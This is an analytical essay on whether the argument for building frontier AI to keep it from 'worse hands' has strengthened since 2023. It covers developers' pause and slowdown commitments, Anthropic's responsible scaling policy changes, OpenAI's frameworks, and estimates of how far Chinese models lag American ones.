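# Keeping frontier AI from worse hands: whether the case has strengthened or weakened since 2023

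## The argument from worse hands and where it stood in 2023

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. They answer questions, write software and can work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Each model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, which a training process adjusts using thousands of specialised chips. Few organisations can afford this. The best-known American ones are OpenAI (ChatGPT and the GPT models behind it), Google DeepMind (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude), Meta, and Elon Musk's xAI. In China, the search company Baidu released an early chatbot, and DeepSeek became famous in January 2025 with a cheap, strong model named R1. Shortly afterwards, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the newsletter ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and one Chinese company could now build models at or near the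 frontier.

Most American developers keep their models' weights on their own servers and sell access. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. Its developer gives up control on release, since users can remove the safeguards and nobody can recall the copies. A competitor can also reproduce some of a closed model's abilities without seeing its weights by training another model on its outputs, which is called distillation. The time between one developer reaching a level of capability and another reaching it is the first developer's lead, or the second's lag.

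Several people who run frontier AI companies have said publicly that the technology could be catastrophic. In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, as Fortune (2023) reported. A common justification for building it anyway is the worse-hands argument, which holds that a developer may, or even should, build frontier AI because otherwise a worse actor would have it first. "Worse" means more careless, more malicious or more oppressive than the developer making the argument.

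### Six premises

Spelled out, the argument needs six claims.

1. Closeness: another actor could soon build comparable systems.
2. Intent: that actor is trying to, and would go on if we slowed down.
3. Comparison: its hands would be worse than ours.
4. Efficacy: our staying ahead keeps the technology from it, or limits the harm it can do.
5. Proportionality: our racing adds less danger than it averts.
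6. Necessity: no safer means would do as well.

The premises about closeness, intent and comparison describe a threat. The argument needs the other three to show that building is the right response, and people who argue from worse hands tend to pass over them quickly. Even if a rival is close, determined and brutal, our building frontier AI first may do nothing to stop the rival from building it second. Most of the premises are also matters of degree. A lag of three months and a lag of three years both count as "soon" to some people, but they support very different conclusions.

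In *Against racing to AGI*, the philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) reconstruct a closely related argument, that a state such as the US should race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as proficient as the most competent humans in every cognitive domain. They identify four assumptions behind it: AGI is feasible soon; whoever controls it while competitors do not can dominate everyone else; a nation's security and prosperity depend on who that is; and somebody else is racing or probably will. They illustrate the view with a prisoner's dilemma. If both sides hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. Only the order of the numbers matters. Each side does better by racing, whatever the other does (4 against 3, or 2 against 0), so both race and end up worse off than if neither had.

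That table describes national self-interest, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum distinguish from the moral claim that one side's victory would be better for the world. The worse-hands argument is a moral claim, and it changes the payoffs. A developer whose only reason for building is to keep the technology from someone worse gains nothing by racing when its rival holds back, so it should prefer mutual restraint to a solo win. It should race if its rival races, but not if its rival would stop. In a prisoner's dilemma, racing is the better choice whatever the rival intends. The worse-hands argument depends on a premise about the rival's intent, and anyone making it must also consider whether that intent depends on what we do. Real developers have other reasons to build, such as money and the hope of curing diseases, and these raise the value of a solo win again. But those reasons need their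 own justification, because the threat of worse hands does not support them.

### Whose hands, and how fast

Three quite different actors can play the part of the worse hands, and the premises fare differently for each.

A careless company is a competitor in the same business, often in the same city, that would skip tests or release too early. It is usually close behind and certainly trying to catch up, but a legislature can bind it. Amodei told ChinaTalk that a law covering one Western developer covers them all, so each can take precautions knowing that the others must too. Necessity is therefore the weakest premise when the argument is applied to a careless company.

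A malicious user is someone who wants a weapon, such as a terrorist group planning a biological attack. Such a user does not have to train a model. In 2023 Amodei listed three routes for bad actors: building their own system, stealing one from a company's servers, or repurposing an open-weight model if a powerful enough one existed. Only the first is a race that a careful developer could win. On the other two routes, the model could come from the frontier developer itself, so it is doubtful from the start that building frontier AI would keep it from malicious users.

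An authoritarian state might use frontier AI to dominate other countries or control its own population. No shared law binds it and its rivals, and few people in democracies doubt that the technology would be in worse hands there. It remains uncertain how close such a state is to having the technology, what it is trying to do, and whether someone else's lead would restrain it.

The argument is also ambiguous about speed, because "we may build" does not entail "we may build as fast as we can". Suppose a developer leads the nearest worse actor by two years and spends six months making its systems safe. It still leads by eighteen months, so the worse-hands argument gives no reason to object to the delay. (Amodei used these figures in the ChinaTalk interview to explain what a lead is for.) This calculation is correct only if the rival's pace does not depend on the leader's. A rival that advances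 partly by copying will slow when the leader slows, so the leader loses less than six months of its lead. If the delay sends customers and engineers to the rival, the leader loses more.

The argument from worse hands justifies building at full speed only when the lead is so thin that any delay would lose it. A closer rival strengthens the reason to keep building but leaves less room to do it carefully. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that not building may simply place AI in the hands of authoritarian powers, but that building too fast is reckless. He recommends pacing, which means deliberately slowing the rate of capability gains without halting development. Several developers have written triggers into their own policies, which are conditions that call for slowing down once they are met.

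### What the developers wrote in 2023

The argument from worse hands predates OpenAI. In May 2015, months before he and others founded it, Altman emailed Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". The email surfaced in a later lawsuit between the two men and appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, along with one from September 2017. In the 2017 email, OpenAI's co-founders Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman told Musk they shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship". They added that the structure Musk was asking for would let Musk do the same, so the worse hands could now be a partner's as well as a competitor's.

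By early 2023 ChatGPT had made the subject public, and the companies were publishing long explanations of their plans. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, published in February, names two of the three kinds of worse hands and implies the third, the careless company. OpenAI listed empowering malicious actors and "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of releasing its models, and wrote that an autocratic regime with a decisive lead in superintelligence could do grievous harm. It justified building AGI by the size of the benefits and its belief that stopping forever was neither possible nor desirable, rather than by the danger of worse hands. It said that a slower final approach would be easier to make safe, and that the leading efforts would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments. It also pointed to a clause in its charter about assisting other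 organisations instead of racing them late in AGI development.

OpenAI came closest to the worse-hands argument that spring in *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), where Altman, Brockman and Sutskever gave two reasons for building the technology. The first was its benefits. The second was that stopping it would be "unintuitively risky and difficult", because costs fall every year, the number of builders is growing, and prevention might take something like a global surveillance regime. This covers closeness, intent and part of necessity, but not comparison. It claims that someone will build the technology, which is weaker than claiming that someone worse will, and by itself gives no reason why the builder should be OpenAI. The post also suggested a rival solution, an international inspectorate modelled on the nuclear one and perhaps an agreed annual cap on capability growth at the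 frontier.

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) makes a different case for working at the frontier, based mainly on research. It argues that some dangers may appear only in systems near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that evidence that large models are dangerous can only come from large models. Worse hands are a secondary concern. Anthropic feared competitive races that could lead "corporations or nations" to deploy untrustworthy systems, and it did not want the most safety-conscious groups to be far behind the frontier. It admitted that its own research might speed up the deployment of dangerous technology and called the trade-off a balancing act. It had shown some restraint, training a first version of Claude in spring 2022 but holding it back from public release until the gap to the public state of the art had narrowed. It also described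 a pessimistic scenario, in which safety proves essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI, and said it should act as though that scenario might be real until it had enough evidence to the contrary. The worse-hands argument is weak in that scenario, because it hardly matters who has the system if nobody can control it.

Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute published the letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). Its signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree quickly. By early May the letter had 27,565 signatures, including those of Musk, the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy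 of Sciences. The signatories described a race between labs. They quoted OpenAI's own remark that it might "at some point" be important to limit the growth of computing power used for new models, and said that point had arrived.

Critics of the letter raised several objections, only one of which was that a pause would help worse hands. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, opposed a pause "because it will simply benefit China" (Prakash, 2023, *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt doesn’t support a 6-month A.I. pause*). He said in the same interview that the dangers might be understated and that companies could end up in a race to the bottom. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, declined to pause and said he preferred regulation. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and told an audience at MIT that OpenAI was not training GPT-5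 and would not for some time (SiliconANGLE, 2023, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says startup currently not training GPT-5 AI model*). OpenAI, the leader of the field, thus rejected the letter but was doing roughly what it asked, at least for its next flagship model. Amodei objected in hindsight, writing in a 2026 essay that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach anyone much about alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their designers intend. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he is right, the pause was a poor idea in 2023 whatever China was doing, but his objection no longer applies once models are strong enough to be worth studying.

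The Future of Life Institute answered worries like Schmidt's in its *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). Its staff wrote that six months was too short for other countries to catch up, and that nobody wins by launching an uncontrollable system. The first claim was probably right in 2023, but it holds only while other countries lag by more than the length of the pause.

Amodei (2023) gave the clearest statement of the argument that year in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, presented to a Senate subcommittee in July. He offered three reasons for someone worried about AI to develop it anyway: the technology has benefits, frontier models are useful for safety research, and relinquishing AI in the United States would hand its power and risks to "adversaries who do not share our values". He also argued that control of the chip supply chain would give America "enough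 breathing room to impose rigorous standards on our own companies", and said that such standards might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. In its fullest 2023 form, the worse-hands argument was therefore a case for building frontier AI while keeping a lead, and for using part of that lead to proceed more carefully.

### Rivals, open models and rules in 2023

OpenAI's closest competitor at the time was Google, another American company. In May Altman told the Senate that OpenAI had no plans to train GPT-5 within six months, from which The Decoder's *GPT-5 is "nowhere close," says OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2023) concluded that Gemini should give Google its most powerful system yet later that year. Musk announced xAI in July, four months after signing the pause letter, and Hagy (2023) described him and Altman as racing each other to superintelligence. Baidu's chatbot,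 Ernie Bot, had disappointed investors in March and cost the company $3 billion in market value. Meta's Llama 2, released in July, was the most prominent open-weight model, and Amodei still described dangerous open models as a future possibility. There was little regulation. Seven American companies had made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and the US had restricted chip exports to China in 2022 but left a loophole that it closed in 2023. China's internet regulator proposed in April that companies pass a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. Fortune (2023) contrasted this with Schmidt's warning and remarked that China was limiting itself. That is partly right, but the draft covered only services offered to the public, so a company could still train any model it kept to itself.

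There was no settled Chinese view of a pause either. Yi Zeng and colleagues ran an anonymous online survey of 566 people across China about the letter's proposal. *Voices from China on “Pause Giant AI Experiments”* (CLAI and CAIEG, 2023) reports that 33% supported a six-month pause of some kind, 31% opposed one and 30% thought it would have no effect. Most respondents already used large models, and they do not speak for the Chinese government, so the survey is weak evidence about intent. It does count against treating China as a single actor with one opinion.

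In 2023, careless companies clearly had both closeness and intent. It was doubtful that China had both, and neither was yet much of an issue for malicious users. The argument was therefore strongest for careless companies, where an ordinary domestic law could have achieved the same result.

### The turn towards China

None of the four company documents from 2023 names China, and neither does the pause letter. Those who did name it, such as Schmidt and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, were outside the labs. Andreessen Horowitz's June 2023 essay, quoted by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, called Chinese dominance the single greatest risk of AI.

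A year later the developers were saying something similar. In July 2024 Altman wrote in the Washington Post that the world had to choose between democratic and authoritarian AI (summarised in Ma, 2024, *Sam Altman issues call to arms to ensure ‘democratic AI’*). He told Axios (2024) that he wanted a "U.S.-led global coalition". The physicist Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, noticed that a strategy was gaining ground in Washington and the AI companies, which Amodei and the RAND Corporation, a policy research organisation, called the "entente". Tegmark argued that it was against America's own security interests. After the Paris AI summit of February 2025, Anthropic listed three matters that governments had neglected, and put the need for democracies to lead ahead of the security risks of AI itself. At about the same time, Amodei told ChinaTalk that he had long thought it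 very important to keep the US ahead of China but was only now talking about it. His Senate testimony, which mentioned adversaries without naming them, is consistent with that account. The public emphasis, at least, changed between 2023 and 2025, though private views may not have changed much.

The change of target matters for the argument, whatever the reason for it. Amodei described US-China relations to ChinaTalk as "Hobbesian international anarchy", with no authority above the two countries that could make both slow down. If he is right, the remedy that works on careless companies is missing, and necessity becomes much easier to defend. Intent and closeness become harder to defend, because outsiders can see less of what a foreign state is doing than a competitor in San Francisco. Comparison looks secure as long as democracies meet a condition Amodei set in a January 2026 essay. According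 to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, they should use AI only in ways that do not make them more like their autocratic adversaries.

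## What leading developers have said would make them slow down

A developer that builds frontier AI only to keep it out of worse hands should be able to say when that reason would no longer apply. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have all written statements of roughly this kind, beginning with OpenAI's 2018 charter.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In its charter, OpenAI promised to "stop competing with and start assisting" any value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. It left the details to case-by-case agreements but suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of the project succeeding in the next two years. The clause applies the comparison premise. If the leading company is as careful as OpenAI, its winning would not put AGI in worse hands, and racing it would only leave less time for safety. But OpenAI alone decides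 whether a competitor is value-aligned, and it would be judging a company that was beating it. The clause also gives OpenAI no reason to stop competing with a leader it considers careless or oppressive.

The charter was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but it is unclear whether the clause still binds the company. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), published in April, set out five principles and omitted the clause, and Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside. Altman did not explain the omission, although he promised there to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. He also expected periods in which OpenAI would have to work with governments, international agencies and other AGI developers to solve serious problems "before proceeding further". A safety problem could therefore justify a delay whoever was ahead, but he named no trigger.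 In an April blog post quoted by Euronews, Altman compared AGI to a "ring of power" that makes people do crazy things and argued that nobody should have the ring, which would rule out OpenAI as well as its rivals.

OpenAI sets out more detailed conditions in its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two thresholds. A model with High capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before deploying it. A model with Critical capability could open up new routes to severe harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards while it is still developing the model. The requirement for Critical models is the firmest reason to slow down in any of OpenAI's documents, because it implies that work on such a model should wait if the safeguards are not ready, whatever competitors are doing.

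The same update lets OpenAI loosen its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective". Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision from Tegmark and others. Read literally, the provision allows OpenAI to relax its requirements only where doing so makes little difference, but once a rival has released a dangerous system, almost any single company's contribution to the overall risk can look small. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

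These thresholds may change. In May 2026 OpenAI still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach (OpenAI, 2026). By August it was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The rewriting began after an upcoming model, Astra, came near the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. The new version could be stricter or looser, but revising a threshold just as a model approaches it invites suspicion either way.

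Google DeepMind has a similar policy, the Frontier Safety Framework. In the February 2025 version, the company wrote that some safeguards benefit society much less unless developers adopt them widely, and that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did. This condition is vaguer than OpenAI's because it does not require a rival to have released anything.

### Anthropic's pause commitment, 2023 to 2026

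Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), which set out the safeguards required at each level of capability. Anthropic committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever it could build more powerful models before it could meet the required safeguards.

There was one exception, for an "extreme emergency", in which Anthropic might loosen its own restrictions. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, quotes the example of a "clearly bad actor" scaling up so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent unless someone stopped it, in a situation where AI would help with the defence. The exception requires most of the premises of the worse-hands argument to hold. The other actor has to be close, determined and worse, and Anthropic's own AI has to be of some use against it.

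The second version, of October 2024, widened the exception. It applied if another frontier developer passed one of the capability thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk. The exception no longer required that the other developer be a bad actor or that Anthropic's AI help counter it. Anthropic reasoned that it would add little to the risk. In return, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk, including the part its systems posed, and to press the US government for regulation.

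The commitment never produced a pause, but Anthropic (2026) credits it with leading the company to develop better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons. In May 2025 Anthropic also activated its ASL-3 safeguards for some models without being sure that they were dangerous enough to need them. That same month it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders. It said the dangers at that level depended little on employees stealing a model.

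In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the pause commitment. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates the safeguards the company will maintain whatever others do from more ambitious ones that it recommends to the whole industry but will not promise to adopt alone. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the field's pace and the careful ones could no longer do their safety work. It based the change on a forecast, saying that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

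Anthropic also gave practical reasons. Tests for dangerous capabilities had given ambiguous results. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high, and a long laboratory trial had not settled the matter. The political climate had turned against regulation. A single company might also be unable to provide the strongest safeguards, and Anthropic cited a RAND report that described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

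Williams and Freund explain that under its old policy, Anthropic started from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors did not match them. Under the new policy, it starts from weaker safeguards and strengthens them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

### The three rows of Appendix A

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, puts the promises that depend on competitors in an appendix. The appendix lists three scenarios: "Anthropic in the lead", "Competitors have strong safety measures" and "General upleveling". Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, so when they apply depends largely on how that phrase is interpreted.

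Anthropic considers a model highly capable if it concludes that the model has crossed a threshold for automating AI research. This can happen in two ways. The first is that Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is that AI progress accelerates to at least twice both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest sustained rate it has seen without significant help from AI. In the second case, it must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause and that the trend will lead to still faster progress.

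Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two years' worth into one. Suppose that in a normal year developers use 3 times as much computing power and their algorithms become 3 times as efficient, for a combined gain of 3 × 3 = 9. Two such years give 9 × 9 = 81, so progress has doubled when a single year brings a gain of about 81, not 18. Anthropic has revised this definition twice since February. In July it decided that the threshold would not be crossed if AI tools were making progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise be but the overall rate was constant or falling. Anthropic wants the threshold to capture the start of runaway self-improvement, and admits that this has been hard to define precisely. A model that falls well short of the threshold could still help someone make a biological weapon.

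**Anthropic in the lead.** The first row applies when Anthropic has or will imminently have a highly capable model, and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. Anthropic will then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and will delay development and deployment as needed until it has one. The obligation ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a "significant lead".

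Anthropic does not define "clear evidence", "soon" or "significant lead". Its duty to delay begins only if it has clear evidence about its competitors, but ends once it stops believing it has a significant lead, so uncertainty counts against delay in both cases. There will usually be plenty of uncertainty, because companies can use their strongest models internally before announcing them. Even if Anthropic had clear evidence, the size of its lead would limit the delay. If it were nine months ahead and counted any lead over three months as significant, it could wait about six months, provided its competitors kept up their pace.

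**Competitors have strong safety measures.** The second row applies when Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor that has, or is about to have, highly capable models can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, and will delay until it can. Because the condition covers every such competitor, a single careless one near the frontier releases Anthropic from the commitment.

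These two rows cover the case where a developer has a safe lead and the case where all the developers are careful. They do not cover a close race in which at least one developer is careless, which is the situation that the worse-hands argument is mostly about and probably the most dangerous of the three. In April, Anthropic added that it "would strongly consider" pausing even in cases that the appendix does not cover, but this is a statement of intent and does not specify what would trigger a pause.

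**General upleveling.** Under the third row, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up if it has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, and if it could adopt that safeguard at similar or lower cost. It will not necessarily delay anything to do so.

Anthropic is the judge in all three cases. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, make the final decisions about risk assessments and the development plans that depend on them. The company must publish a risk report every three to six months. It can still proceed on a version of the worse-hands argument, but it has to make the argument in writing. If it decides that the risk from the industry as a whole is high but wants to go ahead partly because its own contribution is relatively small, it must describe how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors,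 the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this reasoning plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the report. Outside review is required only if the Trust asks for it, or if a report covers a highly capable model and its public version leaves out important information.

### The dispute over dropping the pause

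Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting at Anthropic, defended it as correcting a design mistake. He accepts that moving away from an implied promise to pause was the biggest change in the new policy. In his view, nobody knew enough in 2023 to write binding rules for future systems, and bad rules can force a company to do things that are not good for safety. The old rules also gave the company a reason to deceive itself, he argues, because declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could be ruinously expensive. He doubts that pausing alone would have alerted the world, because the evidence of danger was too ambiguous and the company might have seemed to be raising a false alarm. He does not rule out a unilateral pause in future, but opposes committing to one in advance.

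Williams and Freund, who work at the research organisation GovAI, disliked Anthropic's new policy at first but later accepted parts of it. They fear that dropping the pause makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will weaken their own policies without publishing more in exchange. But they had already thought an actual pause unlikely, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would break. Anthropic's reasoning relies on the necessity premise, that no developer can realistically be careful alone. Williams and Freund argue that if that is true, Anthropic should have been campaigning much harder in early 2026 for regulation that binds every developer.

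The harshest criticism was about trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz recalls that the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger once dismissed a sceptic by insisting that the conditions for pausing were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, said Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. Habryka thinks the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wants people to hold the company accountable for breaking its promise. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing pessimist about AI, said he had never believed the promise.

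Anthropic's defenders can reply that every version allowed for revision and included the exception for competitors. That does not answer Mowshowitz's second objection. Under the 2024 wording, Anthropic could relax only if a competitor had passed a dangerous threshold or was about to, but now Anthropic may pass it first. The "Anthropic in the lead" row restores some of the old restraint, but only for highly capable models and only with clear evidence. Below that level, a company can justify being the first to reach a dangerous capability by citing other developers' possible carelessness, which is a much weaker argument than pointing to a developer that has already reached it.

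### What Amodei and Altman added in autumn 2026

Amodei's September essay, which called for pacing AI development, shifted attention from competition between companies to competition between countries. He had changed his mind because of AI's growing role in building its successors and a serious security incident at OpenAI. He proposed three steps, each depending on more people than the last. First, Anthropic would give outside evaluators access like that of employees, and it committed to this step alone. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from governments because some forms of coordination are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

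Amodei wants to pace AI development without giving up the companies' commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI. Democracies can therefore slow down together only for as long as the lead over China lasts. Slowing down for longer would require an agreement with China that both sides can verify. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger if researchers used the time well. By this reasoning, democracies cannot safely take that much time on their own if China is less than a year behind.

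Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published at the end of November, was blunter about stopping altogether. He called it "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build AI first, because the benefits are great, and because he believes that safe AI is possible. He attached a condition to that last belief: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". Unlike the conditions in Appendix A, this one does not mention competitors. It fits Anthropic's pessimistic scenario of 2023, in which the worse-hands argument loses its force. But the bar is very high, because someone who believes that the next model is dangerous can still believe that safe AI is possible in principle, and so would not have to stop.

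In the November essay, Amodei also rejects one common form of the worse-hands argument. He wrote that the "Race to the Top", his name for making companies compete on safety, means setting an example that competitors feel pressure to copy, not hurrying to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He still makes the worse-hands argument about authoritarian states, and wants the US to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips.

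Altman took a similar position the same day in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where he and Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They wrote that they would rather never build it than give up human control, and that every frontier developer should be willing to promise the same. At each threshold, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before continuing. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model, but they did not specify where the threshold lies or what would count as passing. Altman said the limits could rise as human capabilities and confidence in safety measures grow (Landymore 2026, *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*).

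OpenAI wants these rules to be shared because a company that holds back alone can fall behind. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* likewise says pacing should be handled through collective action among developers, government intervention and international collaboration. This is close to the shared restraint that Musk and the other signatories of the 2023 pause letter wanted.

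### How the conditions match the premises

Most of the conditions depend on how close rivals are, how the developer compares with them, or whether a measure is proportionate. None of those now in force depends on whether staying ahead works, and no developer has promised to slow down if its lead turns out not to keep the technology from anyone. Anthropic's 2023 emergency exception came closest to such a condition, because it required AI to be useful against the bad actor.

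| Date | Source | Condition | What should follow | Premise tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI, charter | A careful, value-aligned project is close to AGI first | Stop competing and assist it | Comparison |
| 2023, dropped 2026 | Anthropic, first RSP | Safeguards fall behind capabilities | Pause, except in an extreme emergency | Proportionality |
| 2025 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework | A model reaches Critical capability without adequate safeguards | Hold back development | Proportionality |
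| 2026 | Anthropic, Appendix A | Clear evidence that no competitor is near a highly capable model | Delay until risk is contained or the lead is gone | Closeness |
| 2026 | Anthropic, Appendix A | All competitors near that level have strong safeguards | Delay until Anthropic matches them | Comparison |
| 2026 | Anthropic, Appendix A | One competitor has a better and affordable safeguard | Try to match it, not necessarily with a delay | Comparison |
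| September 2026 | Amodei | Democracies have a lead over China | Slow down together within that lead | Closeness |
| September 2026 | Amodei | China joins an agreement that others can verify | Slow down further | Intent and necessity |
| November 2026 | Amodei | Anthropic comes to believe that safe AI is impossible | Stop | Proportionality |
| November 2026 | OpenAI | Developers share thresholds, and safeguards are not yet adequate at one of them | Wait until they are | Necessity and proportionality |

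## How far behind Chinese developers are

Most careful estimates from 2026 put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American models that customers can use. News reports from the same year put the gap anywhere from zero to nine months, largely because people measure it differently. The closeness premise depends on the size of the gap, because a developer has little reason to hurry if its rival is three years behind, and no lead to protect if the rival has already caught up.

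### Ways to measure a lag

The most informative way to measure the lag is to compare dates. An evaluator scores every model on overall capability, takes the best Chinese model and finds when an American model first scored as high. If that was eight months earlier, the lag is eight months. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). The forward-looking gap is the time a Chinese developer will need to reach today's American level, so it is a forecast and much less certain.

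Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It estimates the ability of every model together with the difficulty of every test, so it can compare models that have not all taken the same tests. Every model at the frontier of this index since 2023 has been American. Chinese models have matched their scores seven months later on average, and the lag has ranged from four to 14 months, in data that run to about the end of 2025.

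Newer scores from Epoch AI show how the matching works. Kimi K2.6, released by the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 in August 2025 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 153.5 that November, so the American frontier passed K2.6's level five to eight months before K2.6 appeared. The range is wide because progress comes in jumps with each release. Epoch's margin of error for K2.6 is also wide, from 148 to 159, so the average lag across many models is more reliable than the lag of any one.

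The US government's evaluator, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found a similar lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from April 2026. CAISI (2026) ran nine tests covering cyberattacks, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It placed models on a single ability scale by assuming that a model's chance of solving a task depends on the difference between the model's ability and the task's difficulty, and is one half when the two are equal. On this scale V4 was about as capable as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests before it saw the results, and two of them were not public, so developers could hardly have trained for those two. CAISI is not neutral, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as part of an effort to advance American leadership in AI, but its figure is close to Epoch's.

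DeepSeek itself estimated a shorter lag. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reported that V4 fell slightly short of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, and trailed the frontier by "approximately 3 to 6 months". The choice of tests probably explains much of the difference between the estimates. CAISI found that V4 looked about as good as two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek selected.

SPAR Research (2026) compared 194 pairs of self-reported and independent scores for AI models. The companies' own scores were five percentage points higher on average, and the gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

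Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, instead compares the best American and Chinese models at a single date. It puts the gap at 2.7%, down from between 17.5 and 31.6 percentage points in May 2023, according to The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026).

Arena ranks AI models by having people enter a request, compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Arena ranked it above the strongest models on sale from Anthropic and OpenAI at front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). These votes are good evidence of which answers people like, but weak evidence of whether a model could run a cyberattack or a month-long research project, because few voters ask for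 either.

### Why a few per cent can mean eight months

The time a percentage gap represents depends on how fast scores are rising. Three days after K2.6 appeared, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4 on Epoch's index. K2.6 was 7.8 points behind, or about 5%. GPT-4, with a score of 126.0 in March 2023, was only 21% behind GPT-5.5 Pro, so the 5% gap is nearly a quarter of the frontier's gain over three years. Epoch AI puts the frontier's pace since September 2024 at 14 points a year, and at that pace it gains 7.8 points in six to seven months.

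Gaps in percentage scores also shrink when models approach a test's maximum score. On CAISI's scale, each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a given task. GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 12.5 times V4's (3^(460/200)).

On a task that V4 solves half the time, GPT-5.5's odds of success are 12.5 times as high, so it succeeds about 93% of the time. On an easier task that V4 solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 succeeds 99.6% of the time. The same difference in ability produces a gap of 43 percentage points on the harder task and less than 5 on the easier one.

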